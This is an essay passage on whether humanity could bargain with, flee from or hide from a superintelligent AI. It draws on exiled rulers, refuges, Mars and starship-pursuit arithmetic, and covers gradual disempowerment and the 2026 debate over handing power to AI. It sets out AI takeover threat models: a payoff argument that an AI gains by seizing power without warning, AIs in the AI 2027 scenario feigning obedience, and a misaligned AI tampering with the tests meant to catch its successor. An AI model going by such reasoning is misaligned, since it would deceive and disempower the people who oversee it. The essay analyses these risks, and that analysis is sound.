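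Syria is a recent and much bloodier example. Assad belonged to the Alawite minority, about a tenth of the population, and he and his father relied on Alawites to run the army and intelligence services. Many other Alawites were poor and had no influence. When Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, they stayed behind under the rebels who had beaten him.

The new authorities did offer terms to Assad's soldiers. Within a day or so they declared an amnesty for conscripts, and later that month they opened centers where former soldiers could hand in their weapons and settle their legal status. Local officials said 83,000 people did so in Latakia and 40,000 in Tartus, the two coastal governorates where many Alawites live. Others stayed away because they feared retribution.

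*Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions*, published by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria in August 2025, describes what happened next. Revenge killings increased during the winter. On March 6, 2025, fighters loyal to the old government attacked security forces who had come to make an arrest, then ambushed the reinforcements. They killed, captured or injured hundreds of the new government's men. Members of the government's forces and private individuals then massacred Alawite civilians across a wide area. The Commission put the number of people reported killed at about 1,400, most of them civilians and about 100 of them women. A separate Syrian government inquiry counted at least 1,426 dead, including some former soldiers who had made settlement agreements.

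After interviewing more than 200 victims and witnesses, the Commission concluded that both pro-Assad fighters and members of government forces had committed acts that probably amount to war crimes. The killings by government forces and the people alongside them followed a systematic pattern in many places, but the Commission found no evidence that the government had planned or ordered them. It pointed to the lack of policing after Assad's fall, uncertainty about how the new state would punish old crimes, and the new army's inclusion of factions with records of abuse. The Syrian inquiry had by then identified 298 suspects from military factions and 265 linked to armed groups associated with the old government.

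The government's terms gave some protection, since most of the people who accepted them presumably survived. They failed some people because the government had poor control over men who fought in its name, and because a few thousand holdouts started a battle and other Alawites suffered for it. Both problems could recur with AI. If there were many AIs, the one that promised safety might not control the others, although a single AI that kept tight control of its copies would avoid this. People who rejected a deal for humanity could also endanger everyone else, unless the AI was willing and able to tell them apart.

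### A large group that got out

Losing sides have occasionally left in large numbers. When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government moved to Taiwan, and between one and two million people went with it. Chiang needed no promise of safety from Mao Zedong. The Nationalists had governed Taiwan since 1945, and they brought an army of several hundred thousand men, most of the navy and air force, and much of the country's gold. The Communists had few ships to cross the strait, which is 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and that October they lost a landing force of about 9,000 men on the smaller island of Kinmen.

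Luck also played a part. In January 1950, President Harry Truman said that the United States would not defend Taiwan. He reversed himself in June, after North Korea invaded South Korea, and sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

Even this exit covered well under half a percent of China's population, many of them soldiers, officials or their relatives. By its own count, the new Communist government executed some 700,000 people as "counterrevolutionaries" in its first years, including former Nationalist officials and soldiers. The six million people already living on Taiwan did not choose to have their island become a refuge. Nationalist troops had killed thousands of them while crushing an uprising in 1947, and the Nationalist government kept the island under martial law until 1987. To copy the retreat without leaving almost everyone behind, humanity would need room and transport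 for billions of people and a defense that the AI could not overcome.

### Private deals

People with something an AI wants could try to secure only their own safety. An engineer might copy an AI onto outside computers in return for protection for their family, or a government might help disarm its neighbors if the AI spared the government's own citizens. Such a private deal would combine the danger of humans using AI to harm humanity with the danger of AI agents doing harm by themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about the first danger, and 33% said they were more concerned about the second.

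Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), helps explain when such deals are tempting. In this theory, leaders stay in power by satisfying the coalition whose support they need. A leader can buy the support of a small coalition with private rewards, but in a large one each member's share becomes too small, and the leader does better to provide things that benefit everyone.

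Suppose that a leader has 1,000 units to spend. The leader can divide them among the W members of the coalition, or spend them all on protection worth 2 units to every citizen. Members prefer the private rewards when

1,000 / W > 2,

which means when W is below 500. A coalition of 100 would take 10 units each and leave the other citizens unprotected, while a coalition of 10,000 would get only 0.1 each and would rather have the protection.

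An AI bargaining for control would be in the leader's position, and W would be the number of people whose cooperation it needed. If sparing everyone took a negligible share of its resources, it could reward its helpers and protect everyone else too, and the helpers might well insist on that. The temptation to protect only the helpers is greater early on, when sparing everyone would take a significant share of the AI's resources and it would most need human help.

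Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the people who build AI are already thinking in terms of small coalitions. He was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who had defended what Alexander calls Plan C, in which AI companies that take safety seriously race ahead of the others and pause together just before superintelligence becomes dangerous. They then work on making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys try to get the power first. He attributes both to a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one, though he claims only medium confidence.

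Plan C's supporters want an AI that is good for everyone, so the plan is not a private deal. But it would leave a few companies to choose an AI that everyone else might have to live under. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This ranking fairly answers the charge that he prefers a small coalition, but it doesn't help people outside the companies if the wider agreement fails. The difficulty of finding anyone to sign for humanity suggests that the wider agreement could easily fail.

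A large coalition protects people only if the AI needs all of it. Suppose that 100 people could each give an AI the access it wants, and that each has a 99% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the AI would probably find a helper. If it needed all 100 to agree, a single refusal would stop it. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin favors splitting up models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If several parties each held part of them, none could release the model alone. He also wants broader access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That would give more people the means to defend themselves, but for a model capable of making such an offer, it would also increase the number of people who could accept.

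## Is there anywhere humanity could live beyond an AI's reach?

A strait protected Chiang Kai-shek from the army that had beaten him, and the Red Sea and the Saudi police protected Idi Amin. Humanity would need a barrier that works against a superintelligence. People have suggested bunkers, islands, submarines, Mars and other stars as refuges, though mostly from other dangers.

### What distance does for an exile

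The Tanzanian army that drove Amin out had come overland and could not follow him to Jeddah, about 2,500 kilometers from Kampala. Killing him there would have meant sending a few agents secretly to Saudi Arabia. If the Saudis had caught them, Uganda's new rulers would have had a dispute with a much richer state over a man who no longer mattered much.

Some victors accept those risks. Stalin expelled his rival Leon Trotsky from the Soviet Union in 1929, and Trotsky eventually settled in Mexico. He survived a raid on his house by gunmen in May 1940. That August, a Soviet agent who had spent months getting to know the household killed him. Mexico kept the agent in prison for almost 20 years. Few victors have had Stalin's persistence or his network of agents, which may be why Kubota and colleagues found only two assassinations among the leaders who died in exile.

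In the earlier example, a former ruler living abroad costs the rival 1 unit in trouble. Suppose that an attempt to kill the ruler succeeds with probability q and costs C, including the quarrel with the host country. The attempt is worth making only if

q × 1 > C.

Distance lowers q and raises C. If q is 0.3, a C above 0.3 should deter the rival. But a superintelligence that had beaten every government would have no host country to offend and no need for secrecy. Unless a rival AI took over the host's role, humanity's protection would depend only on how hard people were to find and reach.

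### Hiding on Earth

In research on global catastrophes, a "refuge" is a place built to outlast a catastrophe so that the people inside can help civilization recover. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will be able to help with the recovery in ways that nobody outside could.

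Many partial refuges already exist. Switzerland's bunkers have room for its whole population and about a million more people, but hold only four and a half months of food. In 2014, the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, each able to carry over 100 people and stay underwater for more than 90 days. Beckstead also counts the more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, who live without modern technology.

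Apart from Switzerland's, these places could shelter very few people. Advocates of new refuges aim to save the species, not to shelter many more people. One proposal that Beckstead discusses would house as few as 100 people, or one in 80 million, so even a refuge that worked perfectly would protect almost none of the people alive today.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more enthusiastic about refuges than Beckstead is. Their ideal refuge wouldn't depend on Earth's surface, so it would be underground, underwater or in space. It would produce its own food, have people living in it all the time, and be kept secret to protect it from outsiders who survive the catastrophe, such as hungry neighbors.

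Hiding from a superintelligence would be much harder, partly because keeping people alive produces heat. If crops store about a hundredth of the light that falls on them, as in the earlier estimate, then feeding 1,000 people on plants grown under lamps takes at least 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that becomes heat, which the refuge must remove to keep its inhabitants from overheating. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat into rock, groundwater or ice. They also discuss making food chemically, which would use less energy. Either way, a searcher with enough sensors could look for unusually warm groundwater.

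Builders leave records too. During the Cold War the US government hid a bunker for Congress under a resort hotel in West Virginia, and a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. An AI that had taken over would probably have access to the bank records, building permits and satellite images that could reveal a modern refuge.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* considers China and Western Australia as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, when both were highly motivated to keep the virus out. Western Australia is remote and China is not, which suggests that determination can make up for some lack of distance. But by 2022 China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant, which had become more contagious by chance. Unlike a virus, an AI could look for people who were avoiding it and change its methods on purpose whenever the old ones failed.

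Beckstead makes a similar distinction about engineered pandemics. He thinks a disease would be very unlikely to reach every isolated people by itself, but that someone determined to kill everyone could fly over them and spray it. He puts runaway AI in a group of "overkill" disasters, along with alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He spends only a couple of sentences on this and assumes that the AI is hostile.

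Some made-up numbers show why a search is so much worse. Suppose that there are 1,000 hidden refuges and a catastrophe destroys 95% of them, then ends. About 50 survive, and they can start to rebuild. Now suppose that an AI has a 5% chance each year of finding any given refuge. After a century the expected number of survivors is

1,000 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.

After two centuries, the chance that even one refuge is left is about 3.5%. The real odds might be worse, since capturing one refuge could help the AI find others. They would be much better if the AI stopped searching after a few years because the remaining people no longer seemed worth the trouble.

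In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines an AI that spends a century making people dependent on it and then switches itself off everywhere at once. Within months 95% of people are dead, and a few farmers and survivalists hold out with livestock and guns. A good refuge would help at this stage, but then the AI switches itself back on and hunts down whoever is left. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, and tells the story partly to show how little effort an extermination would take.

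Islands and submarines each have an advantage over bunkers. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Turchin and Green, lists converted nuclear submarines among the cheapest ways to survive a global catastrophe. A submarine can move, and water hides it better than almost anything else, but its crew must eventually come up for food, and by then the AI might control every port. An island can feed its inhabitants indefinitely but can't hide them, so it helps only against an enemy that can't cross the water. When Britain exiled Napoleon to Saint Helena in 1815, the island's remoteness helped his captors because their navy controlled the ocean around it.

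### Mars and the AI that could follow

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, has long promoted Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. The usual objection goes back to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk explained in SpaceX's canteen that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of dangers. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

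Hassabis's reply is sharper in other versions. In the New York Times's account, as Gizmodo retells it, he said the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. The investor Peter Thiel, a friend of Musk's, retold the story in a June 2025 interview. In his version, which UnHerd (2025) reports, Hassabis says "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars." Isaacson, who spoke to Hassabis, doesn't include this line, so the famous wording may come partly from retelling.

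Thiel also claimed that in 2024 Musk stopped believing in Mars as a place to build a new society, and quoted him as saying "There's nowhere to go." But in May 2025 Musk told Fox News that colonizing Mars was essential to civilization's long-term survival, and he was still arguing for sending people off Earth in December 2026.

Even a settlement on Mars would probably be within an AI's reach. Mars is at most about 22 light-minutes away, so an AI on Earth could send instructions, or a copy of itself, to any receiver there in less than half an hour. People need many months to make the trip with present rockets and, unlike robots, need air, water and food throughout. A young settlement would also depend on Earth for medicines, spare parts and chips. An AI in control of Earth could stop sending them, so it might not need to attack.

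AI may spread beyond Earth before people do. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports Musk's suggestion that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He also wants to put AI computing on satellites and turn the Moon into an industrial site, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) ("Elon Musk wants to create a backup of humanity's knowledge on the Moon and Mars"). Settlers would probably also rely on AI to run their life support. A colony built this way might survive an asteroid hitting Earth, but it would be a poor refuge from AI.

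### Saving knowledge and saving people

Musk's latest proposal is to store perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He made it in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*, released on December 1, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Резервная копия цивилизации* ("A backup copy of civilization"), notes that Musk gave no dates or technical plan. Musk's model is Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, in which scholars preserve a dying empire's learning to shorten the dark age that follows.

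A few such archives already exist. The sports car that SpaceX launched toward deep space in 2018 carried Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy on a quartz disc, and in 2024 the nonprofit Arch Mission Foundation put a larger collection on the Moon.

An archive would be far easier to protect than a settlement. It can last for centuries without giving off heat or signals, and an AI would have little reason to look for it, since it would probably have the same books. But an archive is useful to humanity only if somebody survives to read it. Musk's example is western Europe after the fall of Rome, where people forgot how to build aqueducts and, by his estimate, took about 500 years to recover. InternetUA calls this too simple, since engineering continued to develop elsewhere. But even in Musk's account, Europeans survived to relearn what they had lost.

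Musk treats the survival of people as a separate problem. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026) ("Musk says superintelligence will far surpass humans"), a Chinese report on the same interview, quotes him as saying that the chance of superintelligence killing all or nearly all people is not zero. He wants people to have more children and to live beyond Earth, partly because humans have shown that they can keep a civilization going and digital minds have not. That is a reasonable argument for keeping people as a backup in case the machines break down. It helps much less if the machines work well and turn against us. For that case, Musk seems to rely on the superintelligence itself rather than on distance. His ideal, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), is a superintelligence that guards humanity.

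### Could a starship outrun a pursuer?

People might try to go much farther than Mars. Suppose that a ship leaves the Solar System at a tenth of the speed of light, and an AI sends a pursuer after it 100 years later at half the speed of light. By then the ship is 10 light-years away. The pursuer gains 0.4 light-years on it every year, so it catches up after

10 / 0.4 = 25 years,

at a distance of 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 light-years from home. The people on board, or their descendants, have been traveling for 125 years.

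More generally, let u be the ship's speed and v the pursuer's, both as fractions of the speed of light, and let T be the head start in years. The pursuer catches the ship after

t = uT / (v − u)

years, at a distance of vt light-years. These are times and distances as measured from home, and the formula ignores the time that both craft take to speed up. For the same ship and the same head start, it gives the following results.

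| Pursuer's speed (fraction of light speed) | Years to catch the ship | Light-years from home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.25 |

The refugees would do even worse if they stopped. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so they could reach it 42 years after leaving and spend the next 58 building a settlement. The pursuer would reach them about eight and a half years after setting out.

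If the two speeds are equal, v − u is zero and the pursuer never catches up. Even a fleeing ship that is slightly slower could stay free for a long time if both were close to the speed of light, which nothing can exceed. With the same head start, and with u at 0.99 and v at 0.999 of the speed of light, the chase lasts 11,000 years.

A ship full of people weighs far more than a machine sent to destroy it. Getting a 1,000-ton ship to a tenth of light speed takes at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about what humanity now uses in eight or nine months. A one-ton pursuer going five times as fast needs about 3% of that energy, and unlike the refugees' ship, it doesn't need to slow down at the end. At these speeds, each kilogram of the pursuer would hit the ship with the energy of a two-megaton bomb.

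Escaping unnoticed would be more promising. An accelerating starship would be easy to detect, but one that had switched off its engines would be extremely faint from 10 light-years away. If nobody had recorded its course, or if it had turned slightly after leaving, the pursuer would have an enormous volume of space to search. A few hundred people might escape this way if they left before an AI was watching the sky, but billions couldn't, because nobody could build and launch enough ships for them in secret.

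Flight also succeeds if the AI has no wish to pursue, unless its other activities bring it to the refugees anyway. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilization with self-copying probes could start to settle other galaxies with a small fraction of one solar system's resources. An AI that expanded like this would reach the refugees' star sooner or later, without looking for them. If its probes traveled at half the speed of light, they would arrive as quickly as the pursuer in the example. The refugees would then face the problem they had left home to avoid, with fewer people and fewer factories.

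### Would an AI leave Earth to us?

People could stay on Earth if AI preferred to live in space. Stock argues that humans live in a thin, wet layer at the surface of one planet, while AI "does best in a cold vacuum" and would prefer space, which has no practical limit. On this view, AI has no reason to compete with us for Earth.

This argument has some merit. Water and oxygen corrode machines, and a solar panel in the right orbit gets sunlight around the clock. Musk's plans for AI satellites suggest that some people already see space as a good place to run AI. If Stock is right, Mars and the asteroids would be among the worst places for people to take refuge, because the AI would be mining and building there.

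But computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, however cold it is, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away and they can only radiate it. A panel at room temperature radiates roughly 460 watts per square meter from each side, so a one-gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometer of panels. A superintelligence could probably manage that, but on Earth it could cool the same data center with river water.

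Stock also concedes that Earth has one attraction besides its people. An AI would need the materials they extract to build anything in space, at least at first. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects the opposite of Stock's picture. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes him as saying that solar panels and data centers will likely cover the whole surface of the Earth.

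Both could be right at different times, with AI filling Earth first and moving most of its industry into space later. That order would kill us if waste heat made Earth unlivable before the move. An AI that already had factories in orbit when it took power could move out in time much more easily. For us to survive, it would then have to keep leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth as it built around the Sun.

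Musk's guess about aliens fits Stock's view. He suggests they may ignore us as people on a passing boat might ignore an island of chimpanzees, because there is nothing to talk about. Chimpanzees can do well on an island that nobody wants, but on the African mainland people have cleared much of their forest for farms and timber, usually without any ill will.

An AI that didn't want Earth might still want to stop the people it left behind from building a rival, which is the motive Soares described. If it left machines on Earth to enforce a ban on advanced chips, people might live comfortably enough, but they would remain within its reach.

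## What if humanity never chooses to hand over power?

A ruler gets a safe exit because he can still withhold something a rival wants. Jammeh held an office that ECOWAS would otherwise have had to take by force. Whether humanity is ever in his position depends on how AI gains power. An AI planning a takeover would probably hide its plans until it had won. Under gradual disempowerment, people might have nobody to negotiate with. A deliberate handover would at least involve a choice. In late 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should want such a handover.

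### Why a takeover would come without an offer

ECOWAS gathered troops in Senegal, next door to Gambia, and making the threat openly strengthened it. An AI would start out on computers that people own and can switch off, so any offer it made would warn them, and they could then shut it down.

Suppose that a surprise attempt would give an AI full control with probability 0.7. If it makes an offer first and people refuse, they will be on their guard, and its chance falls to 0.2. A peaceful deal is worth 0.8 to it, on a scale where full control is worth 1. If people accept with probability a, making the offer is worth

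0.8a + 0.2(1 − a),

which is more than 0.7 only if a is above 5/6. The AI would have to be about 83% sure of a yes, and nobody has the authority to say yes for humanity.

A much weaker AI has less to lose by speaking up. Suppose a surprise attempt to take power would succeed one time in ten, and making an offer first would warn people and cut that to one in fifty. The offer is then worth making even if the chance of acceptance is only a little more than 10%. But people could probably defeat such an AI, so it could hardly ask for the final say over their future, though it might ask them not to delete it.

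*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case, leaves no room for negotiating terms. It expects a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to pursue goals that nobody intended, surpass people economically, scientifically and militarily, and cause human extinction. Christiano's arguments that an AI might care slightly about people are a reason to doubt such confidence about extinction. But the argument that an AI would take power by surprise doesn't depend on extinction, because even an AI that meant to treat people well afterwards could improve its chances by giving no warning.

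### Trusting AI before obeying it

People might also lose the power to refuse while they still seem to be in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has tried to work out when that would happen. His *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) uses "handoff" to cover more than a single chosen transfer, and distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust.

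People have handed off a decision when an AI makes it in practice, even if a person still formally approves it. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor would need to study the vizier's mind rather than the king's. People have handed off trust when their safety depends on an AI choosing not to ruin them. His everyday example is a programmer who lets Anthropic's Claude write most of a codebase. Claude could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice, and the programmer trusts that it didn't.

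Kokotajlo expects people to hand over trust to AIs before they hand over decisions, perhaps long before. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with several colleagues in 2025, by September 2027 the AIs are already on course to take over. For several months after that, company heads and politicians argue about what to do and issue orders, and the AIs obey because pretending to be obedient is part of their plan.

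A difference in timing weakens the comparison with exile. A ruler who boards a plane gives up office and leverage at about the same moment, and knows it. Humanity could lose its leverage when it hands over trust to AI, then debate handing over decisions a year later, when it can no longer refuse.

Kokotajlo still sees reasons to hand off trust on purpose. Two countries on the brink of war might do better to let AIs run their diplomacy. The United States and China might want AIs to enforce an agreement that neither trusts the other's leaders to keep. He guesses, without much confidence, that powerful people will hand off trust too early, while the risk is still high, and hand off decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down.

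One reader of Kokotajlo's draft found the idea of a trust handoff hard to define. The reader pointed out that the employees of almost any company could destroy it if they all decided to, and that workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, yet we don't usually say that shareholders have handed off trust to them. The reader thought it more useful to ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because millions of workers find it very hard to act together in secret and copies of a single AI might not.

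The same reader doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. That seems right, and it's a bigger problem for the exile comparison than for Kokotajlo's vocabulary, because people who don't notice they are giving up power can't ask for anything in return.

### What AI companies are already delegating

The delegation Kokotajlo worries about is furthest along at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divides AI development into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

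AI agents now do most of the work, including writing over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. They also do most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged records. Decisions have shifted to AI the least. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. But Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

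Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain the pressure to keep removing people from a process. If people perform steps that used to take a share s of the total time, and AI makes every other step instantaneous, the process can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s. The limit is fivefold when s is 20%, tenfold at 10% and twentyfold at 5%. Each further cut in the human share adds more speed than the one before, so the temptation to remove people grows as fewer of them remain. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human to respond.

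The report's main concern is a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned AI that helps to train its successor could make the successor misaligned too, and could tamper with the tests meant to reveal this. Ordinary delegation would then have led to a takeover, with the company approving every step.

Pistillo and colleagues want governments to require regular reporting. Their claim that the handoff "will soon be complete" depends on the companies' own forecasts for 2027 and 2028, and companies have often been too optimistic about their schedules. But the incentive described by Amdahl's law doesn't depend on the date, and a company that resisted it would fall behind one that didn't.

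### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of worry from a few companies to all of society. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their economies, states and cultures even if no AI plots to take it from them.

The argument starts with the question of why institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that institutions need people. A company has to attract workers and customers. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, partly because it had needed them in trenches and munitions factories for the previous four years.

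AI weakens the economy's need for people. Once it does a job better and more cheaply than a person, each employer has a good reason to switch, and employers who hold back lose business to those who don't. As wages become a smaller share of income, ordinary households account for a smaller share of spending. Companies then turn to customers who have money, which may be other companies, governments or AI systems acting for them. People could still choose what to buy, but their choices would influence less of the economy.

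The state would also come to need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of taxes and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also staffed its offices and police, the government would no longer need the cooperation of the people it governed, which even dictatorships need now.

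Culture would change too. People now make, choose and pass on nearly all songs, stories and political ideas, so an idea that badly harmed its followers would tend to die out. If AI systems produced most of this culture and kept people company all day, ideas could spread widely because they suited those systems.

The evidence from rentier states is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive oil wealth. Qatar comes about as close as any country to giving its citizens a comfortable life with very little political say. They pay no income tax on their wages and receive generous public services, and in a 2024 referendum they approved an end to elections for the national advisory council, three years after the first such election. But Qatar's rulers share ties of kinship and religion with its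 citizens and employ many of them, and an AI-run state might have no such ties.

Humanity's bargaining power would drain away in the same process. In the earlier example, the rival loses 5 by fighting and 1 by letting the ruler go. Suppose that the 5 stands for the damage people could do by refusing to work, and that AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human work each year. After n years the damage is

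5 × 0.9ⁿ,

which falls below 1 in the sixteenth year. From then on, ignoring people is cheaper than offering them terms. In no single year has anything dramatic happened.

People can still bargain piecemeal along the way. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI or count its output as a writer's work. They succeeded because the studios still needed their scripts. The contract lasted three years, after which the writers had to negotiate again with whatever leverage they had left. Deals like this protect one profession for a while, but nobody signs them on behalf of humanity, and the other side couldn't promise humanity safety.

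### Would people let it happen?

People would keep their votes, and many critics think this is enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by noting that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax AI's earnings and give the money to people who lose their jobs.

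*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how those powers could remain in law but have little effect. Officials come to see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they delegate decisions to AI. People who no longer make decisions lose the expertise to challenge them, which makes further delegation look even more sensible. They end up with voting rights but without the knowledge to use them against the systems that now make the decisions.

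Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could notice the trend and stop it. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, and their success would make them wealthier still. Checks and balances work when one part of society is healthy enough to correct another, but here all the parts would be drifting in the same direction.

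Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks this leaves out most of what societies do when something threatens them. People form movements, pass laws, strike and fight, and countries respond differently. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank.

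There is already some sign of this. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. AI still needs land, power lines and planning permission, so such opposition can slow it down.

Jedlička is probably right that humanity is unlikely to lose power smoothly. But conflict doesn't reliably favor the side that wants to slow down. A country that fears its neighbor may automate its army faster, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. His objection is most helpful as advice about timing, because a strike or a ban is most effective while AI still depends on people. If an early scare led people to demand guarantees at that stage, they would have something like a chance to negotiate terms, even if disempowerment were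 gradual.

### The quarrel over choosing it

Some people would rather choose a handover than drift into one. Scott Alexander, who defends Plan C, has also defended handover in an essay that describes several versions of it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo takes him to favor the fifth, titled "God". As Teslo quotes him in *Handing over humanity* (2026), if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People might then tell it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

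This claim is quite strong if we grant its condition. If an AI really were far wiser than people and wanted what was good for them, overruling it would usually make things worse. Forethought, a research organization, makes a related argument for handing off to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics, because they would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. It answers the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise people by arguing that going without one would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously.

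Teslo doubts that the condition could be met, since it is unclear how anyone would establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, she objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose direction they no longer decided. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Forethought's reply doesn't really answer this objection, because a person can lose self-determination in a deal that benefits many others, and may reasonably want to be asked first.

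Many supporters of handover are more resigned to it than keen on it. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence, and that it was better than everyone dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay, so the figure is best read as an impression. Few people in CIP's international survey preferred AI to decide for them, which suggests that this community's views are far from everyone else's.

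Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, dislikes handover but thinks its critics offer nothing better. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He expects the others to be unstable. For example, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the rest and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it needs a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

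The dispute reached the companies' leaders on November 25, 2026. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees now agreed that people will eventually cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they should, provided it is done safely. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

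Rivals disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control without changing what they build.

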